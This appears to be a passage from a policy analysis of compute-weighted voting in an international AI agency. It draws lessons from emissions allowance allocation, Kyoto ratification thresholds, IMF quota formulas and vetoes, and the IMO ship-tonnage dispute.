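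The study's main estimate depends on a model of what plants would have done otherwise, and its range is wide, from 2.3 million to 10.2 million tonnes. But plants bunched just above the thresholds, which is hard to explain in any other way, and cement executives confirmed the practice in interviews.

In countries where demand had held up, Branger and colleagues found no clear effect. They estimated that plants there produced 0.8 million tonnes less clinker than expected, with a margin of error that easily includes zero. Most of those plants were already above half their historical output and had nothing to gain. With chips scarce, today's compute market is much more like cement in a boom than in a slump. If demand for AI fell and left data centres idle, votes for compute might persuade governments to keep them running.

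The thresholds also achieved little of their purpose. Branger and colleagues calculate that they reduced free allowances by about 4%, while a rule that followed output would have reduced them by about 32%. The cement plants' behavior suggests that members just below a voting threshold would respond more strongly than the average value of a vote implies.

### Power stations and smaller effects

From 2003 to 2008, the NOx Budget Program limited summer emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, from power plants in the eastern United States. Each state chose how to divide its allowances, and eight updated their allocations while 13 fixed them in advance. Lange and Maniloff (2017), in *Updating Allowance Allocations in Cap-and-Trade*, compared plants in the two groups before and after the rules took effect each May.

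On average, updating was worth about 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour to efficient gas plants, at a time when fuel for a typical fossil-fuel steam plant cost two to three cents. Those gas plants used about five percentage points more of their capacity, a rise of roughly 13%. Coal plants did not produce more, and may have produced slightly less, because gas plants were taking some of their sales. The result for gas is clearest when Lange and Maniloff account for the value of the allowances to each plant. When they consider only whether a state updated, the estimate is smaller and could be due to chance.

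The 2021 journal version again finds that output rose at gas plants but not at coal plants. It finds the effect mainly overnight, when demand is low, whereas the working paper had found it at least as strong during the day. Spare capacity probably explains the overnight result, since a gas plant already running at full capacity cannot produce more in response to a subsidy.

The economist Fowlie explains in a working paper that updating encourages firms to increase "whatever activity determines future emissions permit allocations". But Lange and Maniloff report that when Fowlie tested this in the same American programme, by looking at whether idle plants started up again, the effect was not reliably different from zero.

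Neuhoff and colleagues simulated British power stations under two ways of allocating carbon allowances. In the first, every station received allowances for 0.35 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour generated in the previous period, whatever fuel it used. Electricity became cheaper than if the government had auctioned the allowances, but emissions barely changed. In the second, coal stations received 0.75 tonnes per megawatt-hour and gas stations 0.35, and emissions rose well above the auction case. The simulation held electricity demand constant, so it probably understates the effect in both versions, but it shows that the effect depends heavily on what the regulator counts. When allowances are based only on electricity generated, clean plants can earn them as easily as dirty ones. Similarly, an AI agency that gave votes for all compute would reward chips that run medical software as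 much as those that train dangerous models, so the incentive would not specifically favour dangerous training.

Europe provides limited evidence that firms raised emissions before the carbon market opened to get more allowances. Costello and Grainger suggest that firms may have emitted more from 2001 to 2004 because the EU had announced the system in 2001 and would base allowances on those years. But Neuhoff and colleagues report that most member states used averages from periods between 1990 and 2002, much of which had passed by the time of the announcement. National rules differed, so each account may be right for some countries. Neither work measures how much firms emitted in response. Firms could also get a larger share without emitting more. Costello and Grainger cite a study of British allocations in which companies with financial ties to members of parliament did better on appeal.

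An emissions market also has a fixed total number of allowances, a safeguard that compute-weighted voting would lack. If updating gives every firm the same extra reason to emit, the price of allowances rises until it cancels that incentive and total emissions are back within the cap. *Emissions trading with updated grandfathering*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, reports that earlier theoretical work had shown that continual updating need not do any harm in a closed market with a fixed number of firms. Compute-weighted voting would offset the incentive to add compute in this way only if the agency had already capped total compute.

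### Waste gas that was worth more than the product

The strongest responses came from refrigerant makers, whose reward was many times the cost of earning it. Factories that produce the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, which warms the climate more than 10,000 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a factory in a developing country could destroy the gas and sell credits for it to industrialised countries. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that factories could do this for less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits rose above €24 in 2008. Just 19 projects earned over 540 million credits, about a third of all the mechanism's credits.

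The rules limited how much HFC-23 each factory could claim credits for destroying, so that none would make more just to destroy it. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) tested these limits against the projects' own data and found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits. EIA (2010), an environmental campaign group, described two plants that made less of the waste gas whenever credits were unavailable. At several others, yearly output of the refrigerant matched the maximum that could earn credits, although it had been lower or more variable before. EIA was campaigning for stricter rules and covered the same small group of projects, so its account illustrates Schneider's finding more than it confirms it. The World Bank, which had invested in the credits, defended the method.

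*Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examines Russian plants in a parallel scheme for industrialised and former communist countries, which also gave credits for destroying sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas. According to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, three large projects removed the safeguards from their project documents in 2011, and their waste gas then rose to unprecedented levels. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) adds that output of the plants' main product did not rise to match. Waste normally rises and falls with the product, so an innocent explanation is hard to find.

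The damage to the climate was probably smaller than these findings suggest. A later study by the research institute Resources for the Future, which Carbon Pulse describes, found that some Chinese factories had inflated their baselines by raising their refrigerant output between 2001 and 2004, when the scheme was setting those baselines, and then received too many credits. Strictness elsewhere in the scheme left other factories with too few. Over all the projects, the two errors may have roughly cancelled out.

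The reward in compute-weighted voting would be much smaller. If control of the agency is worth $100 billion to C, the votes from C's next unit of compute repay only 6% of its cost, whereas a factory could sell a credit for more than 20 times what it cost to earn. The refrigerant makers also found the cheapest way to raise the number that determined their reward, which had nothing to do with their real business. Governments would look for similar shortcuts. If an agency counted chips without checking what they were doing, a member could keep obsolete ones on its register for the votes.

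### Chinese factories and the Kigali base period

A larger race may have taken place in China between 2020 and 2022. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the gases that the Montreal Protocol controls. HFCs are strong greenhouse gases, though they do not harm the ozone layer. China and most other developing countries agreed to freeze their HFC production in 2024 and then reduce it. Each country's baseline is its average HFC production from 2020 to 2022, plus 65% of an older baseline for the chemicals that HFCs replaced. Chinese companies therefore knew more than three years in advance which years would count.

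Each extra tonne China produced in 2021 raised its three-year average, and so its yearly baseline, by a third of a tonne. China may produce its full baseline through 2028, 90% of it from 2029, 70% from 2035 and 50% from 2040. Over 2024 to 2044, one extra tonne in 2021 therefore gives China the right to make about five and a half more tonnes. The addition to the baseline for older chemicals was already fixed, so producing more did not raise it.

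Individual companies also had to compete with each other, because the Chinese environment ministry later divided the national quota largely according to each company's output in the base period. Producers added capacity and kept selling even when prices barely covered their costs or fell below them. This was especially true of R-32, a common gas in new air conditioners. Chinese industry analysts openly called it a fight for quota. Once quotas took effect in 2024, factories could make far more than they were allowed to sell. The price of R-32 more than doubled within the year, so companies could earn back the losses they had accepted during the base period.

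This looks much like the race in Costello and Grainger's model, but it is weaker evidence than the cement study. Demand for R-32 was already growing as it replaced older refrigerants, and the pandemic disrupted sales in 2020. Companies may also have planned some of the new capacity before they thought about quotas. Isolating the effect would require estimating what each factory would have produced without the base period, as Branger and colleagues did for cement. Still, the low prices suggest that factories were producing more than ordinary demand justified. The base period probably raised output, but by an uncertain amount.

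### Allowances have a price and votes do not

All these firms were competing for something they could sell. A cement company with 100,000 spare allowances could get about €800,000 for them at the 2012 price, and each allowance was worth as much as the one before. An extra vote, by contrast, often changes no decision. This is the main reason to expect states to respond less strongly than cement plants or refrigerant makers.

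But trading also lets a firm that receives too few allowances buy more without raising its output, and lets one that no longer needs its allowances sell them. States can trade favours for votes on particular decisions, but under compute-weighted voting they could not openly buy a larger permanent share of the vote. A member that wanted one would have to add compute, attract it from elsewhere or keep its rivals from getting it. Members would have less motive to seek a larger share than firms in an emissions market do, but they would also have fewer harmless ways to get one.

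### How Kyoto weighted ratifications by 1990 emissions

The Kyoto Protocol used past emissions to allocate influence as well as money. Governments adopted it in December 1997, but it could take effect only after at least 55 states had ratified it, including enough industrialised countries to account for at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States produced 36.1% of the 1990 total, the European Union 24.2%, Russia 17.4% and Japan 8.5%.

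The rule gave large emitters a great deal of leverage but no reason to emit more, because it counted emissions from 1990, seven years before governments agreed on it. At first no country could block the protocol alone, since even without the United States the others had 63.9%. When the American government rejected the protocol in 2001, Russia gained a veto without any change in its own weight, because the other remaining countries had only 46.5%.

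Russia used its position. In late 2001, other governments nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests, from 17.6 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. In May 2004, the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification. Russia ratified the protocol that November, and it took effect in February 2005. By then Russian emissions were about a third lower than in 1990, mostly because the economy collapsed after the Soviet Union ended. If weights had been updated to reflect current emissions, Russia would have lost much of its weight as its industry shrank.

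## IMF quotas and the pursuit of a larger share

Kyoto's weights stayed fixed at their 1990 values. The IMF, which lends to countries short of foreign currency, ties most of its votes to economic data that its staff update every year. Its members have had eight decades to seek a larger share, so its history gives some idea of whether governments change their behavior to gain votes.

Each member has a quota, a sum in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), the IMF's own reserve asset. According to the IMF's *Diriyah Guiding Principles* (2026), the quota determines the member's required payment to the IMF, most of its votes and its share of any new SDRs. It also guides how much the member may borrow. A new member pays up to a quarter of its quota in SDRs or a major currency and the rest in its own currency, according to Beijing Review (2010). When the IMF created about $650 billion of SDRs in 2021,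 members received about $6.5 billion for each percentage point of total quota they held. Governments therefore have more reason to want a larger quota than if it brought only votes.

### How the IMF turns economic data into votes

The IMF's *Quota Formula Review* (2012), a staff paper, gives the formula that members agreed in 2008:

*Calculated share* = (0.5*Y* + 0.3*O* + 0.15*V* + 0.05*R*)<sup>0.95</sup>

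Each letter stands for a country's share of a world total:

- *Y* is GDP, averaged over three years. It blends GDP at market exchange rates (60%) with GDP at purchasing power parity (40%), which allows for lower prices in poorer countries.
- *O* is openness, meaning all payments to and receipts from other countries for goods, services, income and transfers, averaged over five years.
- *V* is variability, or how far a country's receipts and capital flows have swung around their trend over 13 years.
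- *R* is official reserves of foreign currency, gold and claims on the IMF, averaged over 12 months.

The exponent, called the compression factor, slightly reduces large countries' shares and increases small countries' shares. If one country's weighted total is 20 times another's, compression cuts the ratio to about 17. Staff then rescale the results so they add up to 100%.

A member's votes come mostly from its quota, but every member also gets the same number of basic votes. Forethought puts basic votes at about 5% of the total. Because of them, the United States has 17.42% of quotas but only 16.49% of votes. Both figures are from Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (2026).

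The IMF updates its quota data each year, as a compute-weighted voting system with regular updates would. The September 2025 update replaced figures for 2010 to 2022 with figures for 2011 to 2023 (IMF, 2025). New data change a member's calculated share, but its actual quota stays the same until members agree to change it, usually in a general review, which the IMF must hold at least every five years.

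### What a large rise in reserves would buy

Reserves are the easiest part of the formula for a government to change quickly, because it can order its central bank to buy foreign currency and only 12 months of data count. Suppose a country has 2% of the world total in every variable and doubles its reserves while other countries' stay the same. If the world had 100 units of reserves before, the country now has 4 out of 102, or 3.92%. Reserves have a weight of 5%, so its calculated share rises by 1.92 × 0.05, or just under 0.1 percentage points, and compression hardly changes this.

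Most of that gain would never reach the country's actual quota. In the 14th general review, completed in 2010, the IMF used the formula to distribute 60% of the new quotas. Suppose a later review raises total quotas by 50%, distributes 60% of the increase by formula and shares out the rest in proportion to existing quotas. The fraction of a change in calculated share that reaches the actual quota is then

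0.5 × 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.2

The country's gain shrinks to about 0.02 points. If the world's reserves were worth $15 trillion, the country would have bought $300 billion of foreign currency for that gain. Under compute-weighted voting, a member that doubled its compute from 2% of the total would gain 1.92 points, about a hundred times as much, as soon as the agency counted the new chips.

Even very large reserves add little to a country's calculated quota share. China holds the most reserves, but IMF staff found in 2012 that removing reserves from the formula would have lowered its calculated share by 0.9 percentage points, from 8.6% to 7.7%.

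Reserves are also the part of the formula most like compute, because the IMF may want countries to hold smaller reserves. A government that keeps buying foreign currency holds down its exchange rate, which makes its exports cheaper at its trading partners' expense. During the 2008 reform, many members' representatives still saw large reserves as a sign that a country could help finance the IMF. Others warned that counting reserves might reward excessive accumulation. Staff explored a cap but found no clear benchmark for excessive reserves, and the members settled for a small weight.

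The staff paper discusses this concern but names no government that had built up reserves to gain a larger quota. Some may have done so, but governments had much better reasons to accumulate them. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, several wanted enough foreign currency that they would never need the IMF again.

Variability would give governments an even stranger incentive, because a country's calculated quota share rises when its foreign receipts become less stable. The variable has three times the weight of reserves. Still, a finance minister seems unlikely to disrupt the country's exports to gain a few hundredths of a percentage point of quota share.

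### Changing the figures instead of the economy

Falsifying statistics costs a country much less than accumulating reserves. If the country in the example overstated its GDP by 10%, its calculated share would rise by about 0.1 points, roughly as much as if it doubled its reserves.

Governments have misreported figures when an international rule gave them a reason to. Greece joined the euro in 2001 after reporting a budget deficit of 1.8% of GDP for 1999, under the limit of 3%. In 2004 the EU's statistical office revised the deficit to 3.4%. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez compared official growth with the growth of night-time light in satellite images, and estimated that authoritarian governments overstate yearly growth by as much as 35%. The study found more exaggeration among countries too rich to qualify for the World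 Bank's cheapest loans than among poorer countries, which had a reason not to look richer than they were.

These cases show that governments respond to such incentives, but the incentive from IMF quotas is weaker. The Greek figure decided whether the country could join a currency union, so a small change had a large effect. The quota formula has no such cut-off. A poor country that inflated its GDP might also lose cheap loans worth more than the extra quota.

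A government may also value secrecy more than votes. According to Swiss Derivatives Review's *Bretton Woods Transcripts Discovered* (2013), at the 1944 conference that founded the IMF, the Soviet Union opposed having to report its gold holdings, although gold counted towards quota in the original formula. A government with a secret military data centre might likewise give up the votes it could get by declaring it.

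### Bargaining over ranks and variables

Countries have sought larger quotas mostly by bargaining, and they began before the IMF existed. Raymond Mikesell, the US Treasury economist who drew up the first formula, recalled in a 1994 memoir that the official Harry Dexter White had specified the ranking in advance, with the United States first, followed by Britain, the Soviet Union and China. Mikesell tried dozens of combinations of data until one produced roughly the results White wanted.

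At the conference, delegates bargained over the ranking again. The economist Mandeng quotes minutes in which American delegates discuss a Soviet demand for "ten percent, or some such amount" and agree that the country deserves more than its economy would justify, because the Allies need it to win the war. They say trade does not justify ranking China above India, but "we have got to keep China happy" to defeat Japan. The conference gave the Soviet Union a quota of $1.2 billion out of $8.8 billion, or 13.6%, but the country never joined. China received $550 million and India $400 million.

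The formula has changed several times since. In the early 1960s the IMF expanded it to five formulas, which gave somewhat higher quotas to small, open economies. In 2000 a group of outside experts proposed replacing them with a single formula that used only GDP and variability, but members did not agree on a replacement until 2008. That formula was also a compromise, and many members still consider it flawed.

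Members argue hard over the variables because the choice moves a lot of quota. For the 2012 review, IMF staff removed reserves, then variability, then openness, until only GDP was left. The table shows how each step changed six countries' calculated shares, in percentage points. The steps do not always add up exactly because of rounding.

| Country | Calculated share | Without reserves | Then without variability | Then without openness | Total change |
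|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.1% | +0.7 | +0.8 | +3.3 | +4.8 |
| China | 8.6% | −0.9 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Germany | 5.8% | +0.3 | +0.1 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| India | 2.4% | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Netherlands | 2.1% | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.5% | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

A formula based on GDP alone would have increased the United States' share by 4.8 percentage points. To gain as much through growth, the country would have had to increase its GDP, trade, variability and reserves by about 40% while those of the rest of the world did not change, which would cost much more than negotiating for a different formula.

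The Netherlands does well from openness partly because of how the IMF counts trade. If a Dutch firm imports parts, assembles them and exports the product, the formula counts the parts on the way in and again on the way out. Staff would have preferred to count only the value each country adds, but lacked the data. Some members also wanted to leave out trade within the euro area, arguing that trade in a shared currency carries less risk. Staff were not persuaded, because the euro crisis had shown that countries inside a currency union could still need IMF loans.

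Rich and poor countries disagree over which measure of GDP to use. Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025), in *A Challenging Imperative*, argue that market exchange rates undervalue developing economies. Their preferred formula would raise the weight of GDP to 85%, count more of it at purchasing power parity, and drop openness and reserves.

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes a proposal to cut the IMF votes of large carbon dioxide emitters, which would penalise an activity instead of rewarding it. The American share would fall from 16.5% to 5.65% and China's from 6.08% to 5.26%. The think tank objects that a country's emissions are unrelated to its ability to support the IMF's work. That objection would not apply to an AI agency that cut votes for compute in order to limit compute, but the American loss suggests that such a rule would be hard to negotiate.

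Members have sometimes made one-off quota increases outside the general reviews. In 2006 they raised the quotas of China, South Korea, Mexico and Turkey, whose economies had clearly outgrown them. China's share rose from 2.98% to 3.72%, and South Korea's from about 0.8% to 1.35%. The four countries did gain from their growth, but only after years of waiting and a vote of the whole membership.

An AI agency should expect similar arguments over compute. Members would have to decide whether to credit a data centre to its owner's country or its host country, whether to count old chips, and how to compare different chip designs.

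### The gap between calculated shares and votes

China's economy has since grown much faster than its quota. Colodenco and colleagues calculate that applying the formula strictly would give China 13.84% of the votes; it has 6.08%. Japan has 6.14%, though its economy is about a fifth the size of China's by their measure. A similar rivalry exists at the World Bank, where Vestergaard and Wade describe Japan as determined not to let China overtake it. In the decade or so after the 2012 paper, China's calculated share rose by around five points, but its share of the votes did not change.

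Of the 16 general reviews so far, nine have raised quotas, and the last two have not changed anyone's share. The 16th ended in December 2023 with an agreement to raise every quota by 50%. Bretton Woods Project's *Strained multilateralism* (2026) reports that the IMF responded to the lack of realignment by drawing up general principles for future reviews, the Diriyah principles of April 2026. They commit members to bringing quotas closer to countries' economic weight but also to "avoiding excessive change" in any one review. Members have also agreed to work on a new quota formula but have not agreed on what it should contain.

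The 50% increase had still not taken effect by mid-October 2026. It needs the consent of members with at least 85% of quotas, which is impossible without the United States, and the US government needs approval from Congress. The journalist David Lawder reported that a spending bill passed in March 2026 left the increase out. In May the IMF extended the deadline for consent by another six months, to 15 November, according to its *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still seeking approval on 14 October and wanted later reviews to use a new formula.

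A government that built up its economy to gain IMF votes would have to wait for a quota review that changed members' shares, win the argument over the formula, and then wait for the US Congress to approve the change. The process would take longer than most finance ministers stay in office.

### Why the American veto matters more than the American share

The IMF decides most matters by a simple majority of votes, but changes to quotas and to its founding treaty need 85%. Any member with more than 15% of the votes can therefore block them, and only the United States, with 16.49%, has enough. It would keep this veto if it lost 1.4 percentage points but not if it lost 1.5. China could double its share to about 12% and still not have a veto, though it would need fewer partners to block a decision.

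The United States has mainly had to keep its share of votes above the threshold for a veto, or make sure that the threshold fell with its share. The founders required 80% of votes to change quotas. Amendments in 1969 and 1978 raised the requirement to 85% and applied it to more decisions, which let the United States keep its veto when its share later dropped below 20%.

Colodenco and colleagues calculate that strictly applying the present formula would cut the American share to 13.99%. They consider this unachievable because the United States can veto the change that would end its veto, and they quote the Brazilian economist Nogueira Batista: "veto power is used to protect veto power". A group of 134 developing countries has asked for a different reform, raising basic votes to 11% of the total. On current quotas, that would leave the United States with about 15.6% of the vote, just enough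 to keep its veto.

The threshold also lets Congress delay the 50% increase without losing influence, because no increase can take effect without American consent. If every other member could raise its quota by half while the United States did not, the American share of quotas would fall from 17.42% to 12.3%, and the country would lose its veto.

Under compute-weighted voting, a leading state that already had a veto could likewise protect it by opposing any change to the required majority. But its share of the votes would fall automatically as other states added compute, and it could not vote to stop that. It would instead have to add compute itself, restrict its rivals' supply, or refuse to join an agency without a fixed veto.

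### How far the IMF's experience applies to compute

IMF members have had little reason to pursue economic growth for the sake of a larger quota, because a country that becomes richer gains far more from the extra income than from the extra votes. Much the same is true of compute, at least while data centres remain as profitable as they are now.

Quotas also cost money, though less than they seem to. A member pays most of its subscription in its own currency, and the rest gives it a claim it can use to get foreign currency if needed. Even so, as of May 2025, two members had still not accepted the increases they were offered in the 14th review (IMF, 2025). Votes for compute would cost nothing beyond the price of the chips unless the agency charged dues. In the earlier example, where control of the agency was worth $100 billion to C, the votes from C's next unit of compute were worth $0.9 billion.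 Dues of $0.9 billion per unit would cancel C's incentive to add compute for votes, but A would object to paying that much, because the votes from its next unit were worth only $0.4 billion if it valued control as much as C did.

The main deterrent to quota-seeking is probably that quota revisions are slow and negotiated, and compute-weighted voting would remove it. If an agency recalculated votes from a chip register every 90 days, a government could gain votes from a new data centre within months. IMF members have never had an automatic rule, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how states would respond to one. They might have tried harder to enlarge their quotas if every new trillion dollars of reserves had immediately brought more votes.

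The difference in purpose matters even if the incentive proves weak. A government that grew its economy to gain IMF votes would be doing what the IMF was set up to encourage, whereas an AI agency that capped total compute but weighted votes by it would be rewarding what it had to limit.

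## Ship tonnage and influence at the maritime organisation

IMF quotas depend mostly on things a government cannot easily change, such as the size of its economy and trade. Registered ship tonnage has at times decided how much say a country had over the rules for ships, and it is easier to change. A shipowner can transfer a ship to another country's register and keep the same crew, cargo and route. A data centre's owners and customers can also change on paper, even though the data centre stays where it is. An AI agency would therefore have to decide which country to credit with each data centre's compute.

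### How ships get a nationality

A merchant ship takes its nationality from its flag state, the state that registers it. The flag state issues or oversees the ship's safety certificates and has legal authority over it at sea. Some states register only ships whose owners are based in the country, while others run open registries, which accept foreign owners. Critics call these registries "flags of convenience". In FreightWaves' *Liberian flag challenges 'flags of convenience'*, Liberia disputes the label because it implies that owners use the registries to evade regulations.

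Shipowners choose open registries mainly to save money. A Norwegian owner could run a ship more cheaply under the flag of Panama or Liberia, which let owners hire crews from anywhere. Open registries also tend to offer quick registration and little or no tax on shipping profits. Norway, Denmark, Germany and several other maritime countries lost so many owners that they set up new registries to keep others from leaving.

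As a result, the countries with the largest registered fleets are not those whose companies own the most ships. The table uses January 2026 figures from *Maritime and other transport*, published by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. The percentages are shares of the world fleet's carrying capacity, which is about 2.5 billion tons.

| Largest registries | Share | Largest owners | Share |
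|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 18% | Greece | 16% |
| Panama | 14% | China | 15% |
| Marshall Islands | 13% | Japan | 10% |

Registered fleets can also change size quickly. allAfrica's *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry* (2026) reports that Panama's fleet shrank from 230.5 million to 196 million gross tons (a measure of ships' size) in the first eight months of 2026. The Liberian and Marshall Islands fleets each grew by 8.7%. If votes were proportional to tonnage, Panama would have lost 15% of its votes in eight months, even though most of the ships probably kept sailing as before.

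### The election of January 1959

The Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), now the International Maritime Organization (IMO), held its first assembly in January 1959. The assembly had to elect a Maritime Safety Committee of 14 states with an important interest in maritime safety. The founding convention required at least eight of them to be "the largest ship-owning nations".

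The International Court of Justice's *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960) records that the secretary-general gave delegates a list of members in order of registered tonnage, with Liberia third and Panama eighth. Britain proposed a separate vote on each of the eight committee places, going down the list until eight countries had won a majority. Liberia and the United States wanted the assembly to accept the top eight automatically, but lost. The assembly then rejected Liberia by 14 votes to 11 and Panama by 14 to 9, and elected the countries ranked ninth and tenth instead.

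The British delegate argued that neither Liberia nor Panama could contribute much to maritime safety, and that ships had to genuinely belong to a country to count as its fleet. The Dutch delegate added that a country's registered tonnage might not reflect its importance as a shipowner. The United States replied that the assembly had no choice, given the word "largest". Its delegate thought it unacceptable to exclude two countries with 15% of the world's active fleet. The United States had a stake in the result because American companies owned many of the ships under both flags.

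Norway later suggested measuring real ownership by taking the tonnage under a country's flag, subtracting foreign-owned ships, and adding ships that the country's nationals had registered abroad.

### Why the Court chose registered tonnage

At Liberia's request, the assembly asked the Court for a non-binding advisory opinion. On 8 June 1960 the judges decided by nine votes to five that the assembly had not set up the committee in accordance with the convention.

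The majority first used the drafting history to decide whether "elected" allowed the assembly to reject a country that met the test. A 1946 draft had reserved nine of 12 seats for the largest ship-owning nations. India objected that countries with few ships also had important interests in safety, and the negotiators settled on eight of 14. Every version gave the largest ship-owning nations a majority. The Court reasoned that this guarantee would be worthless if the assembly could choose which countries counted as the largest.

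The judges then had to decide what "ship-owning" meant. The convention had taken effect once 21 states had joined, seven of them with at least a million gross tons each, and nobody had asked who owned those ships. Earlier treaties, such as the Load Line Convention of 1930, treated a ship as belonging to the country that registered it. The majority also thought registered tonnage was "practical, certain and capable of easy application", whereas the nationality of every shareholder would be hard to find out. The Court quoted Britain's own delegate, who had told the assembly that looking into shareholders' nationalities would be unnecessarily complicated.

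Judge Moreno Quintana, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Moreno Quintana* (1960), objected that registering ships differs from owning a merchant fleet, which serves its country's economy and trade and needs a "genuine link" between the owner and the flag. Bishop (1960), a digest of the case under the same title, reproduces a narrower dissent by the Court's president, Helge Klaestad. In Klaestad's reading, a country had to be a large shipowner and also have an important interest in safety, and the assembly was free to judge the second condition. The majority replied that a country with one of the eight largest fleets necessarily had such an interest.

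One of the majority's arguments, which bears directly on AI, was that the committee's safety rules would work only if the states with jurisdiction over most of the world's ships applied them. The American submission in the International Court of Justice's *Written Statements* similarly argued that only the flag state can adopt and enforce safety rules for a ship. On this view, a seat should go to the government that can enforce the rules rather than the one whose citizens earn the profits. The argument is strong if flag states use their authority, but Britain's complaint was partly that Liberia and Panama lacked the expertise to do so.

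### What happened to the seats

The assembly accepted the opinion. In April 1961, according to IMCO's *Report on Request by the First Assembly for an Advisory Opinion* (1961), it dissolved the committee, confirmed what the committee had done so far, and decided to form a new one that followed the Court's reading. *Intergovernmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1961), a note in the journal *International Organization*, lists the 14 new members. They included Liberia but not Panama, probably because other fleets had overtaken Panama's by then.

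IMCO's *Amendment to the Convention on the Intergovernmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1965), in force from 1968, enlarged the committee to 16 members. The assembly would elect eight of them "from among the ten largest shipowning States", so it could now leave out any two of the ten. In 1978 another amendment opened the committee to every member of the organisation, so tonnage no longer decides who sits on it.

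### Where tonnage still counts

Each IMO member has one vote, but registered tonnage still affects whether the organisation's rules take effect. Many of its conventions need ratification by a minimum number of states that together hold a minimum share of world tonnage, a double test like Kyoto's. The 2009 Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling needed 15 states with 40% of the tonnage, as well as enough recycling capacity. It had enough states but too little tonnage until Liberia joined in June 2023, on the same day as Bangladesh, a major ship-recycling country. The convention took effect two years later.

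States with enough tonnage can also stop a rule after members adopt it. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* explains that states with more than half of registered tonnage can overturn a decision by objecting in writing. Under the IMO's main pollution treaty, objections from a third of the parties have the same effect. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together have about 45% of the world's carrying capacity. The legal test uses gross tonnage, which gives slightly different shares, but the three are clearly close to a joint veto.

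Members with more tonnage also pay higher dues. In 1959 the organisation charged Liberia $16,278, of which $14,278 depended on tonnage. Norway owed less, $15,295, but won a seat on the safety committee that year, while Liberia did not. Dues still depend mainly on tonnage, so a larger registered fleet costs a member more, as more compute might if dues were based on it. However, a registry can pass the cost on to shipowners through its fees.

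### Whether states attracted ships to gain influence

Open registries seem to have begun as a business. Panama was registering foreign ships in the early 1920s, more than 30 years before the maritime organisation first met. Shipowners pay registration fees and yearly charges, and private American companies run the Liberian and Marshall Islands registries for those governments.

Panama has also given up tonnage deliberately. Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, reports that Panama removed ships belonging to the shadow fleet, which carries oil in defiance of sanctions, and set age limits for others. The government had found that cargo ships and tankers more than 15 years old accounted for over 70% of its ships' detentions in foreign ports. The registered fleet shrank by 1.9%. Panama might have accepted this loss to protect the reputation of its registry as a business, but it would have been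 slower to act if it wanted tonnage for influence.

Liberia pressed the 1959 dispute as far as The Hague, which suggests that it cared about influence once it had the ships. But wanting to keep a seat is weak evidence that it had sought the ships to get one. A seat on one technical committee was also a modest prize compared with a share of the votes in a powerful agency. Shipping therefore gives little support to the fear that states will build up an activity to gain votes, though it gives much more to the fear that they will fight over how to count it.

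### How open registries have used their weight

Open registries have a reason to oppose strict rules, because their customers can leave, but their safety records are better than this incentive suggests. According to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026), the five largest open registries (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) each had at most one negative mark on 19 criteria. The International Chamber of Shipping, which compiles the table, represents shipowners, many of whom use these flags. But the criteria include foreign ports' inspection results, which the registries do not control.

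Those inspections are probably a large part of the explanation. A port can inspect and detain a foreign ship whatever flag it flies, and inspectors check ships more often when their flags have poor records. Owners lose money while a ship is detained, so they have a reason to avoid a careless registry.

The three largest registries have taken different sides on climate rules. In April 2025 IMO members approved the Net-Zero Framework, which combined a fuel standard with a price on emissions, and Panama voted for it. Before the vote on final adoption that October, the United States threatened countries that backed the framework with port bans, visa restrictions and sanctions. A week later members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision by a year, with Panama in the majority, according to Ship & Bunker's *Climate Groups Urge Panama to Back IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Panama has since joined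 Liberia and Argentina in proposing a plan with no carbon price.

Liberia had opposed the framework before the October vote. allAfrica's *Liberia Pushes to Strip Carbon Price From Global Shipping Climate Deal* (2026) reports that Liberian officials argued a carbon price would make food, fertiliser and exports more expensive for developing countries. The Marshall Islands, low coral atolls threatened by rising seas, also runs an open registry but supported the framework in spring 2026, according to Sea and Job. Large registered fleets gave all three countries influence but did not determine how they used it.

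Tonnage did not decide the outcome either. Liberia and Panama have about 32% of the world's carrying capacity, 18 percentage points less than they would have needed to overturn the framework on tonnage. The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition, and neither has a registered fleet large enough to explain its influence. Tonnage did help them make their case. gCaptain reports that the US State Department stressed how much tonnage some backers of the rival proposals had.

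The latest talks ended on 4 December 2026 without a vote on the framework. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes an outline that would start with one set of emission targets instead of the framework's two, and let companies invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into a common fund. Members will negotiate a new text in April, and the rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, according to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026).

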